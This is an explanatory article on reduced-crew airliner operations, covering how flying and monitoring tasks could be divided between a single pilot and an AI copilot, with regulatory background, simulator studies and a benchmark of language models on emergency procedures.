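# Sharing flying and monitoring between human pilots and AI in reduced-crew operations

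## The two-pilot cockpit and the proposals to reduce it

Airliners fly with two pilots at the controls. One flies the aircraft; the other watches, checks and does most of the remaining work. Reduced-crew operations have fewer pilots at the controls than today's rules require for that kind of aircraft. Researchers have debated them since about 2000, and aircraft manufacturers now propose them for passenger flights. In one version, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In another, only one pilot is aboard, with help from a colleague on the ground, software, or both.

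### One minute of cruise

Suppose a jet is cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain sits on the left and the first officer, or copilot, on the right, each with a set of flight controls. On this flight the captain is the pilot flying, the crew member who controls the flight path at a given moment. The first officer is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and the pilot flying, calls out deviations and does the tasks that don't involve controlling the flight path.

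An air traffic controller clears the flight to climb to 37,000 feet. The first officer reads the number back over the radio. The captain dials 37,000 into the autopilot's control panel, and the first officer confirms the figure on the display. This is a cross-check, in which a second agent checks an action or decision to catch slips and mistakes. The captain starts the climb, and both pilots read the flight mode annunciator, a line of text on the main display that shows what the autopilot is doing. During the climb, the first officer compares height, speed and track with what the crew intended. If the speed starts to drop, as it can when a crew selects too steep a climb in thin air, the first officer calls it out and the captain corrects it.

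The captain was flying during that minute, but may never have touched the control column. Under *AC 120-71B* (2017), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the pilot flying stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot has control. A pilot flying who needs to do something distracting must first give the controls to the other pilot and become the pilot monitoring. One pilot assigns the role aloud and the other accepts it aloud, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring can also take over without being asked. If the pilot flying doesn't answer two successive challenges, the airline's procedures may call for the pilot monitoring to announce "I have control" and fly. Failure to respond can be a sign of incapacitation, a loss of fitness to fly that may be obvious (unconsciousness) or subtle (confusion, drowsiness).

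Either pilot may fly, whatever their rank. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, the captain decides before each flight who will fly it or which parts of it, and the two pilots normally share the flying and monitoring roles over a working day. At some airlines, one pilot flies the descent and approach on every arrival, and the other takes over for the landing. Authority, the power to carry out a task, can therefore pass between the pilots in seconds, while the captain remains in command and keeps responsibility, meaning they are answerable for the safety of the flight.

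The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA dropped that term in *AC 120-71A* (2003), saying it "misses the point" because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all showed how much depended on that pilot as a monitor. SKYbrary counts the cross-check among the most important reasons for having two pilots.

### From five to two

A long-range airliner of the early 1950s could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the end of the 1980s, new airliners needed only the pilots. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, attribute the loss of each role to new technology. Better radios replaced the radio operator, and new navigation equipment replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems, remained until the 1980s, when electronic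 flight management and automatic systems monitoring made the job obsolete.

Supporters of smaller crews see the next cut as a continuation of the earlier ones. They can point out that airline pilots now do almost no hand-flying. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts it at no more than ten minutes of an average flight. But the earlier cuts are a weaker precedent than they seem. They removed three specialist posts and always left two pilots to check each other, whereas going from two pilots to one removes that check.

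### The arrangements now on offer

The proposals use the terms extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot operations (SiPO) to describe how many pilots are at the controls and for how long. They suggest that a ground copilot, an AI copilot, or both could do the missing pilot's work.

| Arrangement | Who is awake | Where they are | Who can reach the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pilot crew (today) | Both pilots | Cockpit | Both pilots |
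| eMCO, during cruise | One pilot; the other rests, usually asleep | One in the cockpit, one in a rest area | The pilot flying; the resting pilot only after waking and returning |
| SiPO | The only pilot | Cockpit | That pilot, plus any ground operator or onboard system in the design |
| Ground copilot | The pilot aboard and the ground operator | Cockpit and ground station | The pilot directly; the operator by data link |
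| AI copilot | The pilot aboard; the software runs throughout | Cockpit; the software is in the aircraft's computers | The pilot; the software only as far as its designers connect it to the controls |

Under eMCO two pilots are aboard, but one flies alone during cruise while the other rests. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes what manufacturers propose. The crew may begin a solo segment only if the autopilot is engaged, no failure aboard would force them to end the segment early, and they expect no weather or airspace problems that would do so. The pilots brief each other before and after the segment. If one of the conditions for solo flight lapses, the pilot flying calls back the resting pilot, who will at first suffer from sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that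 follows waking.

European crews already do something like this on a small scale in "controlled rest", when one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. An eMCO segment would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the pilot flying would have to keep a lap belt on throughout. Rutten and colleagues note that healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks, about the length of a segment.

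In SiPO, one pilot is at the controls from departure to arrival, with no second pilot on board to wake. EASA treats SiPO as a possible later stage, after eMCO. Manufacturers want eMCO for long flights, where crews need rest anyway. Xu and colleagues report that researchers recommend SiPO only for short routes, because a pilot with no one to talk to gets bored, tired and less watchful.

A ground copilot is a person at a ground station who does part of the second pilot's job over a data link. The reviewers distinguish three versions of the role. A dispatcher looks after many aircraft at once, a "harbor pilot" helps several aircraft through normal departures or approaches around an airport, and a remote pilot attends to one aircraft that is in trouble. In a NASA scheme, the ground crew watches several flights while all is well and switches to one-to-one support when something goes wrong. If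 the pilot aboard is incapacitated, a ground operator takes over as captain and lands the aircraft remotely, which requires a working data link. Schmid and Stanton, who modelled such a design, concluded that if the link also fails, only an automatic landing system on board may be able to recover the aircraft.

### An autopilot and an AI copilot

An AI copilot is an onboard system that takes over some of the second pilot's flying, monitoring or advisory tasks. Airliners have had autopilots for decades, so what would be new about an AI copilot needs explaining.

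When an engine fails in cruise, a conventional autopilot keeps trying to hold the height and course that the crew selected. The warning system detects engine readings outside their limits and displays the checklist that engineers wrote for that fault. Both work by fixed rules and leave the pilots to judge whether the nearest airport, with a short runway and a storm approaching, is a better choice than one forty minutes further on. Xu and colleagues likewise say that this kind of automation carries out tasks its designers defined in advance, and that a human has to step in when something happens that the designers did not foresee. An AI system trained on data and expert knowledge might cope with some situations that nobody wrote a rule for. It could then share tasks and control with the pilot more as a colleague does.

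Systems on the AI side of that line differ in how much they do. NASA researchers had ground dispatchers try a planning tool that combines weather, terrain, runways and the condition of the aircraft into a ranked list of places to land. In the cockpit, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI organises information for the crew, compares options and marks what is uncertain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists it among ten finalists in a September 2026 EASA competition. Kairós insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker. An AI copilot that chose the airport and flew there would be a much bigger step. In June 2026, EASA extended its thinking on AI to "advanced automation", including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

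This matters for a reduced crew mostly because of the cross-check. A machine with fixed rules can verify that the pilot dialled in the altitude the controller gave, but it can't warn the pilot that a diversion is a bad idea. Rutten and colleagues expect aircraft systems to cross-check some predictable tasks, but certainly not every task and decision with current technology. When Xu and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021, it was an open question whether to fill the gap with better automation or with AI. Their preliminary advice was to use automation for ordinary conditions and AI for complicated ones.

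### Money and pilots

The obvious motive for eMCO is crew cost. Long-haul flights carry one or two pilots beyond the basic pair so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. With eMCO the pair could take turns resting, and Rutten and colleagues say the aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. But they do not expect an economic benefit under present law. Limits on working hours also help determine how many pilots a long flight needs, and the researchers found no sign that regulators intend to relax them for eMCO. There would also be spending on new training and on systems that detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the aircraft safe until help arrives and keep one person's workload down. The business case for eMCO therefore seems to depend on relaxing the working-hour limits as well as allowing one pilot at the controls, and the first change gets much less attention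 than the second.

The financial case for single-pilot airliners looks better. Schmid and Stanton found three economic models that supported long-term savings, but none included the cost of developing the aircraft, its procedures and the ground equipment. Converting existing airliners does not seem to pay, because most of the cockpit electronics would need to be redesigned and replaced. Any savings would therefore have to wait for new aircraft types.

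The other motive is an expected shortage of pilots. Xu and colleagues cite a forecast that 42 percent of American airline pilots would retire within ten years and that the accumulated shortfall would reach 40,000 by 2035. More recently, *Airbus Forecasts Aviation Services Market to Double by 2045* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Airbus expects aviation to need 2.44 million new workers by 2045, but that figure covers the whole workforce and is weak evidence about pilots.

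Opponents think the shortage is irrelevant. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation, the union leader Sara Nelson calls the proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The federation has joined a campaign by pilots' unions against eMCO, which it describes as the manufacturers' idea, backed by some airlines. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers in selling aircraft. A survey cited by Xu and colleagues found that the public would accept a single pilot if given assurances about the pilot's health and the technology, and if tickets were considerably cheaper.

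### The rules today

European law sets the minimum number of pilots by type of aircraft. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) requires at least two pilots on every jet, and on every turboprop with more than nine passenger seats, for flights at night or under instrument flight rules. Nearly all airline flights meet these conditions. Smaller turboprops and piston-engined aeroplanes may fly with a single pilot if the operator meets further conditions. Helicopters need two pilots if they have more than 19 passenger seats, or more than nine when flying under instrument flight rules.

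A companion rule, the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.100 Composition of flight crew*, which Britain kept when it left the EU, forbids an operator to fly with fewer crew than the aircraft's flight manual requires. Changing the two-pilot rule would therefore not be enough for an airliner whose manual requires two pilots. The same provision lets another qualified crew member relieve a pilot at the controls during the flight. One pilot may also be alone for a while when the other takes a controlled rest or goes to the toilet. Single-pilot jets already fly outside airline service, and Schmid and Stanton cite Embraer's Phenom 300 business jet as an example.

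As of December 2026, eMCO and SiPO are still proposals for airliners. EASA concluded in 2025 that research had not sufficiently shown eMCO in current cockpits to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The FAA has since ended single-pilot exemptions for several Cessna Citation jets (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). EASA now wants new cockpit technology to be proven with two pilots aboard before it considers smaller crews, and its first general rules for AI in aviation were still a draft in September.

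## Dividing the tasks between the pilot and the AI

Function allocation means deciding which human or machine does each task. In a reduced crew, most of the tasks to allocate are the second pilot's, so a designer needs a full list of them before dividing anything, and the manuals supply only part of that list.

### What the second pilot does

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study, reviews earlier research on crews and examines 14 accidents in which the pilots prevented a worse outcome. It concludes that a second pilot shares the workload, communicates, covers gaps in the other pilot's skill or experience, helps in emergencies, watches the instruments and notices when the other pilot is unfit to fly.

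Some of the division between the pilot and the AI is the ordinary split between flying and monitoring, which saves time in an emergency. In simulator studies, pilots flying alone, or with a colleague resting, took longer than two-pilot crews to start the right checklist. Radio calls kept interrupting the checklist for the pilots flying alone.

The two pilots also look at different things. Eye-tracking studies show that during takeoff the pilot flying looks out of the window more, while the pilot monitoring pays more attention to airspeed and the systems display. A single pilot has to cover both. In one experiment, crews faced unreliable airspeed readings and a warning light. Two-pilot crews were twice as likely as single pilots to notice the light before a more obvious alarm went off (67 percent against 33 percent). Among crews with one pilot resting, 56 percent noticed it in time.

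Other parts of the job are harder to write down. Pilots sitting side by side can read each other's posture and silences, so they may notice when a colleague is confused. This matters most in subtle incapacitation, when the affected pilot may look well and be unaware that anything is wrong. Pilots also adjust to each other. After one captain said he was out of practice on the aircraft and needed backing up, the first officer watched him more closely. An AI copilot would do neither unless somebody had included them in the list of tasks.

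Crews also depart from procedures when the procedures don't fit. After an engine broke up on Air France flight 066, the flight management computer gave a cruising level that didn't account for the drag of the damaged engine, and the crew descended in steps to a different one. Smaller adjustments are routine. Sarter and colleagues cite observations and interviews at American Airlines in which pilots had to adapt a standard rule or procedure on 42 percent of flights because of weather, air traffic or technical problems.

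Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite a 2013 FAA report on flight-path automation that covers major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunction was a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. So in about a quarter of the incidents, the crew faced a malfunction without written instructions, and automation with fixed rules would have had no rule to apply.

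Rescues are a biased sample because they leave out flights where both pilots failed, such as TransAsia flight 235, whose crew shut down the working engine without a proper cross-check. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* reports that analysts find human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, and that supporters of smaller human roles use this figure to justify them. But the Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which researchers found no data on how often pilots' actions prevent accidents. Without that number, nobody can say how much safety the second pilot adds overall. A designer can still ask who will do each item on the list.

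### Methods for dividing the list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air navigation and traffic control, published eleven statements on what people and machines each do better. They considered people better at improvising, judging and recognising patterns, and machines better at responding quickly, repeating tasks and calculating. Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each task to whichever side performs it better. In cruise, for example, the machine would track the fuel and the pilot would decide whether to divert.

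SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European research project, recommends Fitts's list as a starting point because it is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and makes designers consider the limits of both humans and machines. But the list treats those limits as fixed, and machines have since become much better at recognising patterns. It also encourages the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. A pilot who supervises an autopilot instead of flying by hand has a different job, with less practice at flying and less to do until something goes wrong. Xu and colleagues trace today's cockpits to Fitts's logic and blame it for leaving pilots "out of the loop", too detached to deal quickly with a complicated surprise.

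Levels of automation describe how a task is divided between human and machine on a scale, rather than as a choice of one or the other. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. If a flight has to divert, for example, a computer at level 1 gives no help in choosing the airport. At level 3 it narrows the airports to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the pilot approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the pilot, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the pilot.

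A later version, from 2000, gives a separate level of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This helps describe systems that are highly automated in some of these steps but not others. A ground proximity warning system detects a risk of hitting the ground and recommends a manoeuvre, but leaves the flying to the pilot. An automatic ground collision avoidance system detects the same risk and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

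The scale gives designers and regulators a common vocabulary, and some evidence suggests that intermediate levels keep people more aware of what is going on than high levels do. Problems arise when designers treat the levels as stages to progress through. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report said that using them as a development roadmap had been "unproductive", because a mission consists of many functions whose allocation changes from moment to moment. SafeTeam adds that the levels describe a design without showing which level to choose. Under the 2000 method, designers learn how a choice affects people only when they evaluate it, after they have spent money on it.

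Neither method covers timing in much detail. To study it, designers can draw an operational event sequence diagram, which shows side by side what the human and the machine each work out and do as a scenario unfolds. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, used such diagrams on an AI assistant for airport control towers. The assistant works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway, and changes it if, say, an arriving aircraft speeds up. The diagrams helped the team find points where the controller and the assistant could understand the situation differently. If the connection to the display failed, the assistant's new order would not reach the controller. An unannounced training flight would appear on radar but not in the assistant's sequence. A controller starting a shift would have to understand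 the current order immediately.

The same technique could reveal a moment in cruise when an AI copilot has replanned the route and the pilot is still working from the old plan. It is fairly quick, since each analysis in the tower project typically took one to five days plus preparation. However, a diagram covers only the scenarios that somebody thinks to draw, and somebody must first propose the division of tasks that it is used to test. Xu and colleagues counted 27 publications on functions and tasks in single-pilot flight, some of which used these diagrams. As of 2021, many were still comparing methods, few had tested their results in experiments, and none offered a complete division of tasks.

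Design around interdependence, or "coactive design", starts from what the human and the machine need from each other. For each task, designers list who could do it and who could help. They then work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. If the AI copilot tracks the fuel, for example, the pilot must be able to see the fuel figure and the readings behind it, know when a warning would come, and request a new calculation for a different route. The AI copilot must receive any route change the pilot makes.

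This method comes closest to describing what two good pilots do, and it keeps the human involved in the work. It is also the most laborious of the four. SafeTeam warns that the initial task analysis can be prohibitively expensive, and that the results can go out of date as people adapt to the new system and employers give them more to do. For a reduced crew, the expense seems justified at least for tasks that involve a cross-check, because the agents depend on each other most in those tasks.

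European projects have turned these ideas into guidance for designers. SafeTeam wrote its guidance for people with little training in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. It guides them through analysing the present work, allocating the functions and assessing the risks of the result, and aims for 80 percent of the benefit at 20 percent of the cost. HAIKU, the project behind the tower assistant, produced more detailed guidance. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out HAIKU's 165 requirements and applies them to the tower assistant and two cockpit prototypes. A designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and a pilot or controller go through the requirements together. When Kirwan and colleagues tried an earlier version on the tower assistant, one question revealed that some trial participants had missed the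 arrows marking a changed sequence. Such checks can improve an existing allocation, but designers still have to choose it.

### When one agent acts and another answers for it

An authority–responsibility mismatch arises when one agent has the authority to carry out a task but another is responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues point out that the responsible agent then has to monitor the other, which is a task in itself. Their example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode relieves the pilot of a difficult manoeuvre, but depending on its design, the pilot may have to check the displays frequently to make sure it is working.

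So automating a task saves the pilot work only if

time to do the task > time to check the machine's work + (chance of finding an error × time to fix it).

COMBI, one of HAIKU's cockpit prototypes, illustrates how checking an AI's suggestions can take up most of the time they save. When weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate, a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find another suitable airport. COMBI proposes up to three in less than a minute. If the pilots, who remain responsible for the choice, then spent four minutes verifying each of three airports, the whole process would take about 13 minutes and save almost no time. If they accepted the top suggestion unchecked, they would save the time but be responsible for a decision that no human had examined. Designers can reduce this problem by making suggestions quicker to check, and COMBI does let pilots query the reasons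 for its selection.

Checking also competes with the pilot's other tasks. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University computer simulation of five electric delivery drones making 60 flights in a day. One drone had a failing battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when the monitoring took place. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and every form added tasks and messages. Busy agents put off monitoring until it was too late to help. Because the agents were simulated and the drones were small, the result is weak evidence of how often an airline pilot would miss something. But it does show that designers need to account for the work monitoring adds.

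Captains already answer for work that first officers do. A captain can rely on much of that work without repeating it because a first officer has a licence, also answers for their own conduct, and can say when they are unsure. An AI copilot would need a long record of reliability and a dependable way of signalling doubt before a captain could reasonably rely on its work to the same extent.

Neogi and colleagues argue that a safety analysis should not count on a pilot to correct a fault if the pilot would lack the time, situational awareness or practised skill to do so. Making a pilot responsible in such a case means little, because the pilot could not control the outcome.

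### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI applications by how the human and the machine share decisions. EASA (2024) extended its guidance from Level 1, in which the AI assists, to Level 2, in which the AI can take decisions automatically under human oversight. The HAIKU paper interprets the two parts of each level roughly as follows.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Can the human override it? |
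|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the human with machine learning | Human | The human makes the decisions |
| 1B | Acts as a cognitive assistant, for example by giving advice | Human | The human makes the decisions |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a division fixed in advance, and reports back | Human sets the goal; the AI decides within its tasks | Yes |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, takes the initiative and negotiates | Human and AI together | Yes |
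| 3A | Runs the operation | AI | Yes |
| 3B | Runs everything | AI | No |

For a reduced crew, the important boundary is between 2A and 2B systems. A 2A system helps with the pilot's goal and needs no shared understanding of the situation. At 2B, the human and the AI share that understanding and can redistribute tasks as they work. The HAIKU paper finds no 2B systems in civil aviation today. A pilot monitoring who questions a bad decision, or takes on extra work when a colleague is struggling, is working much closer to 2B than to 2A, so a 2A system could take over many of the second pilot's tasks without replacing the second pilot.

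The levels leave out details that can be important. HAIKU classes its tower assistant as 2A, although the assistant implements a new runway sequence if the controller does nothing for a short time, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Another 2A system might wait for approval, which is level 5. The two behave almost alike when the human is alert, but if the human is distracted or unconscious, the first acts anyway while the second keeps waiting. A designer therefore needs to specify, for each task, what the system does if the human doesn't respond.

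According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's proposed rules start with Levels 1 and 2. EASA's work on Level 3 is still exploratory.

### Who may change the division during a flight

A fixed allocation gives each task to the same agent throughout the flight. Pilots can learn it and regulators can test it. However, it stays the same even when circumstances make it unsuitable. For instance, a pilot assigned to the radio would still have to handle every call while dealing with smoke in the cabin.

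The pilot can instead choose how to divide the tasks. Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, describe research on single-pilot flight that used a "playbook" interface. The pilot delegates a group of tasks to the machine without specifying every step, much as a team captain calls a play and the other players know their parts. Xu and colleagues report that pilots in early tests thought the interface helped them work with the system. It leaves authority with the pilot, but delegating takes attention, which is scarcest when the pilot most needs help, and an incapacitated pilot can't delegate at all.

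In machine-triggered allocation, the system itself reassigns tasks between the pilot and the machine. Xu and colleagues suggest encouraging pilots to fly by hand when they have little to do, and letting the machine fly when they are overloaded or need to plan. HAIKU has built a more cautious system, FOCUS, for a single pilot startled by a sudden event such as a lightning strike. Sensors measure breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and an eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze. If the pilot seems startled and is looking in the wrong place, FOCUS highlights the instrument that matters. The pilot keeps control throughout and can switch the help off. In two simulations with airline pilots, FOCUS helped them quickly understand the situation again.

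An AI that can reassign tasks on its own can help a pilot who is too overwhelmed to ask. But it has to assess the pilot's state correctly, and a pilot who doesn't notice the change may not know who is doing what. Pilots may also fear that recordings of their heart rate will count against them in medical fitness reviews. A sensible compromise would be to fix who controls the flight path in normal operation, let the pilot delegate other tasks, and have the AI step in unasked mainly with help that is easy to cancel, although cancellable help would not be enough for a pilot who can't respond.

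### Six cruise tasks

Suppose the captain is flying alone in cruise, with an AI copilot, while the first officer sleeps. The allocation below is an invented example.

| Task | Who acts | Who checks | Who answers for it | Monitoring this creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold height, course and speed | Autopilot | Captain and AI copilot | Captain | The captain regularly checks the flight path and the autopilot's mode |
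| Enter a newly cleared altitude | Captain | AI copilot compares the entry with the controller's instruction | Captain | The captain has to notice if the AI copilot missed or misheard the instruction |
| Track the fuel | AI copilot | Captain, at set intervals | Captain | The captain compares the AI copilot's figure with a separate source |
| Choose a diversion airport | AI copilot proposes; captain chooses | Captain, with a dispatcher on the ground | Captain | The captain verifies weather, runway and fuel, and considers whether the list omits a better airport |
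| Work through a checklist after a fault | AI copilot reads the steps; captain carries them out | AI copilot confirms each step | Captain | The captain judges whether the checklist fits the fault |
| Watch the captain for drowsiness or confusion | AI copilot | First officer, if an alarm sounds | Airline | The airline tests the sensors and reviews alarms; the first officer has to wake and judge whether an alarm is real |

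The captain is responsible for five of the six tasks but performs only one of them, the altitude entry, without help. The captain must check something in each of the other four, and a fault in cruise could require several of them at once. An engine failure, for example, would require a checklist, a new fuel calculation and perhaps a diversion while the captain was still watching the autopilot. A designer who counted only the tasks taken over by machines would overestimate the help the captain gets.

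The fuel check also depends on where the second figure comes from. In 2005 Tuninter flight 1153 ran out of fuel and came down in the sea off Sicily, killing 16 people. Maintenance staff had fitted gauges meant for a smaller aircraft, which showed plenty of fuel when the tanks had no usable fuel left. A captain and an AI copilot reading the same faulty gauge would agree on the wrong figure. Comparing the gauge with the fuel loaded minus the fuel burned would give them a chance to catch the error.

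Monitoring the captain differs from the other tasks because people can't reliably notice their own confusion, so the captain can't be responsible for it. Today the first officer does this simply by sitting in the next seat. In the example, it requires sensors, an alarm to wake a sleeping colleague, and an airline that takes responsibility for the whole arrangement.

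## Choosing who flies and who monitors

People are bad at catching their own mistakes, so a designer should not give the flying and the monitoring to the same agent. With one human and one AI copilot, either the human or the AI flies, and the other monitors.

A captain using an autopilot remains the pilot flying. An AI takes over that role only when it chooses the height, speed and route, for example by deciding when to descend and how fast. But for the human, watching an autopilot for hours is much like watching an AI, so evidence from today's cockpits is useful in both cases.

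### What a crew loses without a second pilot

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes an experiment in which NASA and the FAA measured the loss. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver towards Albuquerque in stormy weather. They flew in pairs, alone, or with one pilot resting behind a device that blocked sight and sound. When something broke, the resting pilot could return after two minutes. The cockpit had no new aids, and the pilots got no training in flying alone, so the experiment shows what happens when the second pilot leaves and nothing takes over the work.

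The table covers three of the six failures, with six runs for each type of crew. The electrical results come from *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) and *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues).

| Failure | Measure | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot |
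|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak | Time to start the right checklist | Baseline | About three times as long | About three times as long |
| Broken generator drive shaft | Runs in which the crew did the critical checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Broken generator drive shaft | Runs in which the cabin lost pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Both generators lost | Runs in which the cabin lost pressure | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

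After the hydraulic leak, crews with a resting pilot were delayed mostly by the two-minute wait for that pilot to return. Five of the six pilots at the controls left the checklist until then. The single pilots were slow because the leak had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while finding the right page of the handbook.

The last row shows the limits of adding a second pilot. After both generators failed, the air-conditioning units that pressurise the cabin kept switching off and had to be reset repeatedly, which no crew did. Two pilots with the same training had the same gap in their knowledge. Only one crew, a pilot flying alone, kept its cabin pressurised.

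All the crews landed, but Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, reports that crews of every type made errors and that single pilots made more than crews with a resting pilot. Pilots called flying alone unacceptable even when nothing failed. The sample was small, with six runs per cell, and pilots may have reasons besides safety to dislike the idea. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report later trials of eMCO itself, commissioned by EASA.

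One captain's solo run shows the kind of error a monitor is there to catch. Controllers had cleared the flight to descend to 9,000 feet, and the captain had already set that altitude when the hydraulics failed. The captain asked to fly a holding pattern while working on the problem. The captain meant to select the mode that holds altitude but selected "flight level change" instead, in which the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. When the captain slowed down for the hold, the aircraft started to descend. It lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before the captain noticed, and even then the captain blamed the wrong setting. This is mode confusion, in which a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

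### The human flies and the AI monitors

*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) lists the jobs of a monitoring AI: cross-checking the flight path, watching the automation's modes, and flagging any mismatch between what the aircraft is doing and what the pilot intends. To do these jobs for the captain in the holding pattern, an AI copilot would have to complete four steps in a few seconds.

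The system would first have to sense the state of the aircraft, which is easy because altitude, speed and autopilot mode already exist as data on board. Sensing what the pilot has noticed is harder. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews several systems that try to do this, including an eye-tracking assistant called FETA. It compares the pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots and plays an alert such as "check speed" when the pilot has neglected an instrument for too long.

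Next, the AI would have to infer what the pilot intends. The altitude setting still read 9,000 feet, which would have misled the AI into thinking the captain wanted to descend. Only the radio call asking for a hold showed that the plan had changed. An AI monitor therefore has to follow the conversation with air traffic control as well as the switches. In experiments in the 1990s, a German-designed assistant called CASSY inferred the pilot's intent and issued alerts when the pilot's actions didn't fit the situation.

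The AI would then compare the action with the procedure. Designers can take the standard from experts, as they did for HARVIS, an assistant that monitors speed, glide path and aircraft configuration on approach and suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing) when they stray too far. Seven professional pilots made more accurate and timelier go-around decisions with it. Another system, the Cognitive Shadow, learns the standard from the pilot's own past decisions and alerts the pilot when a new one doesn't match. Its models of three individual pilots predicted about 89 percent of their decisions. Such a system could catch a tired pilot's uncharacteristic decisions, but if a pilot habitually continues bad approaches, it would learn to expect them.

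Finally, the AI has to choose whether to stay silent, make a callout or intervene. The captain's aircraft was losing nearly 100 feet a second, so waiting ten seconds to be sure would have meant losing about 1,000 feet, which may be all the vertical distance between two airliners at cruising height. Speaking too readily also causes problems. When five pilots tried FETA, it drew their eyes to the neglected instruments, but in easy conditions it slightly increased their workload and speed errors, and its voice could interfere with radio calls. Later researchers substantially reduced unnecessary alerts by basing alerts on flight data as well as the pilot's gaze, so that the system stayed quiet about an unwatched instrument if its reading was fine.

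The AI needs to be most certain when it intervenes. COGPIT, a design from 2003, would have moved from alerts to suggestions to temporarily taking control, depending on how impaired the pilot seemed. If the pilot is merely mistaken, a callout is usually enough and leaves the pilot in charge. In the holding pattern, a good callout would have been "Descending, flight level change", because it gives the symptom and the cause.

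An assistant that only answers questions would not have helped, since the captain didn't know there was anything to ask. Pechlivanis and colleagues emphasize teaching pilots to phrase requests to AI systems well, and cite tests in which structured requests raised the average score for task success from 2.8 to 4.6. This skill is useful for planning a diversion, but a monitor has to point out problems without being asked.

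### Language models as the monitoring pilot

The pilot monitoring watches the pilot flying and, in an emergency, works through most of the procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the emergency work. The researchers built a software cockpit for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and wrote 73 emergency tasks from the manufacturers' handbooks. The tasks include restarting a failed engine, dealing with an electrical fire and lowering stuck landing gear.

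Each run starts with an instruction worded as if from the pilot flying, who then says nothing more. The model reads instruments and sets switches through software commands. The simulated engine starts only if the model has first set the fuel and ignition correctly, so the model can't just declare it running. The tasks include 259 safety constraints, such as not restoring electrical power before a fire is out. A violation still counts if the model later corrects the switch. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal and breaks no constraint.

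Twelve models did each task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs, and the worst in 12.3 percent. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4 percent of the tasks. If its failures had been random, that figure would have been about 38 percent (0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726), so some tasks were consistently hard for it. But much of the unreliability came from variation between runs of the same task. Across all the models, 31 percent of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

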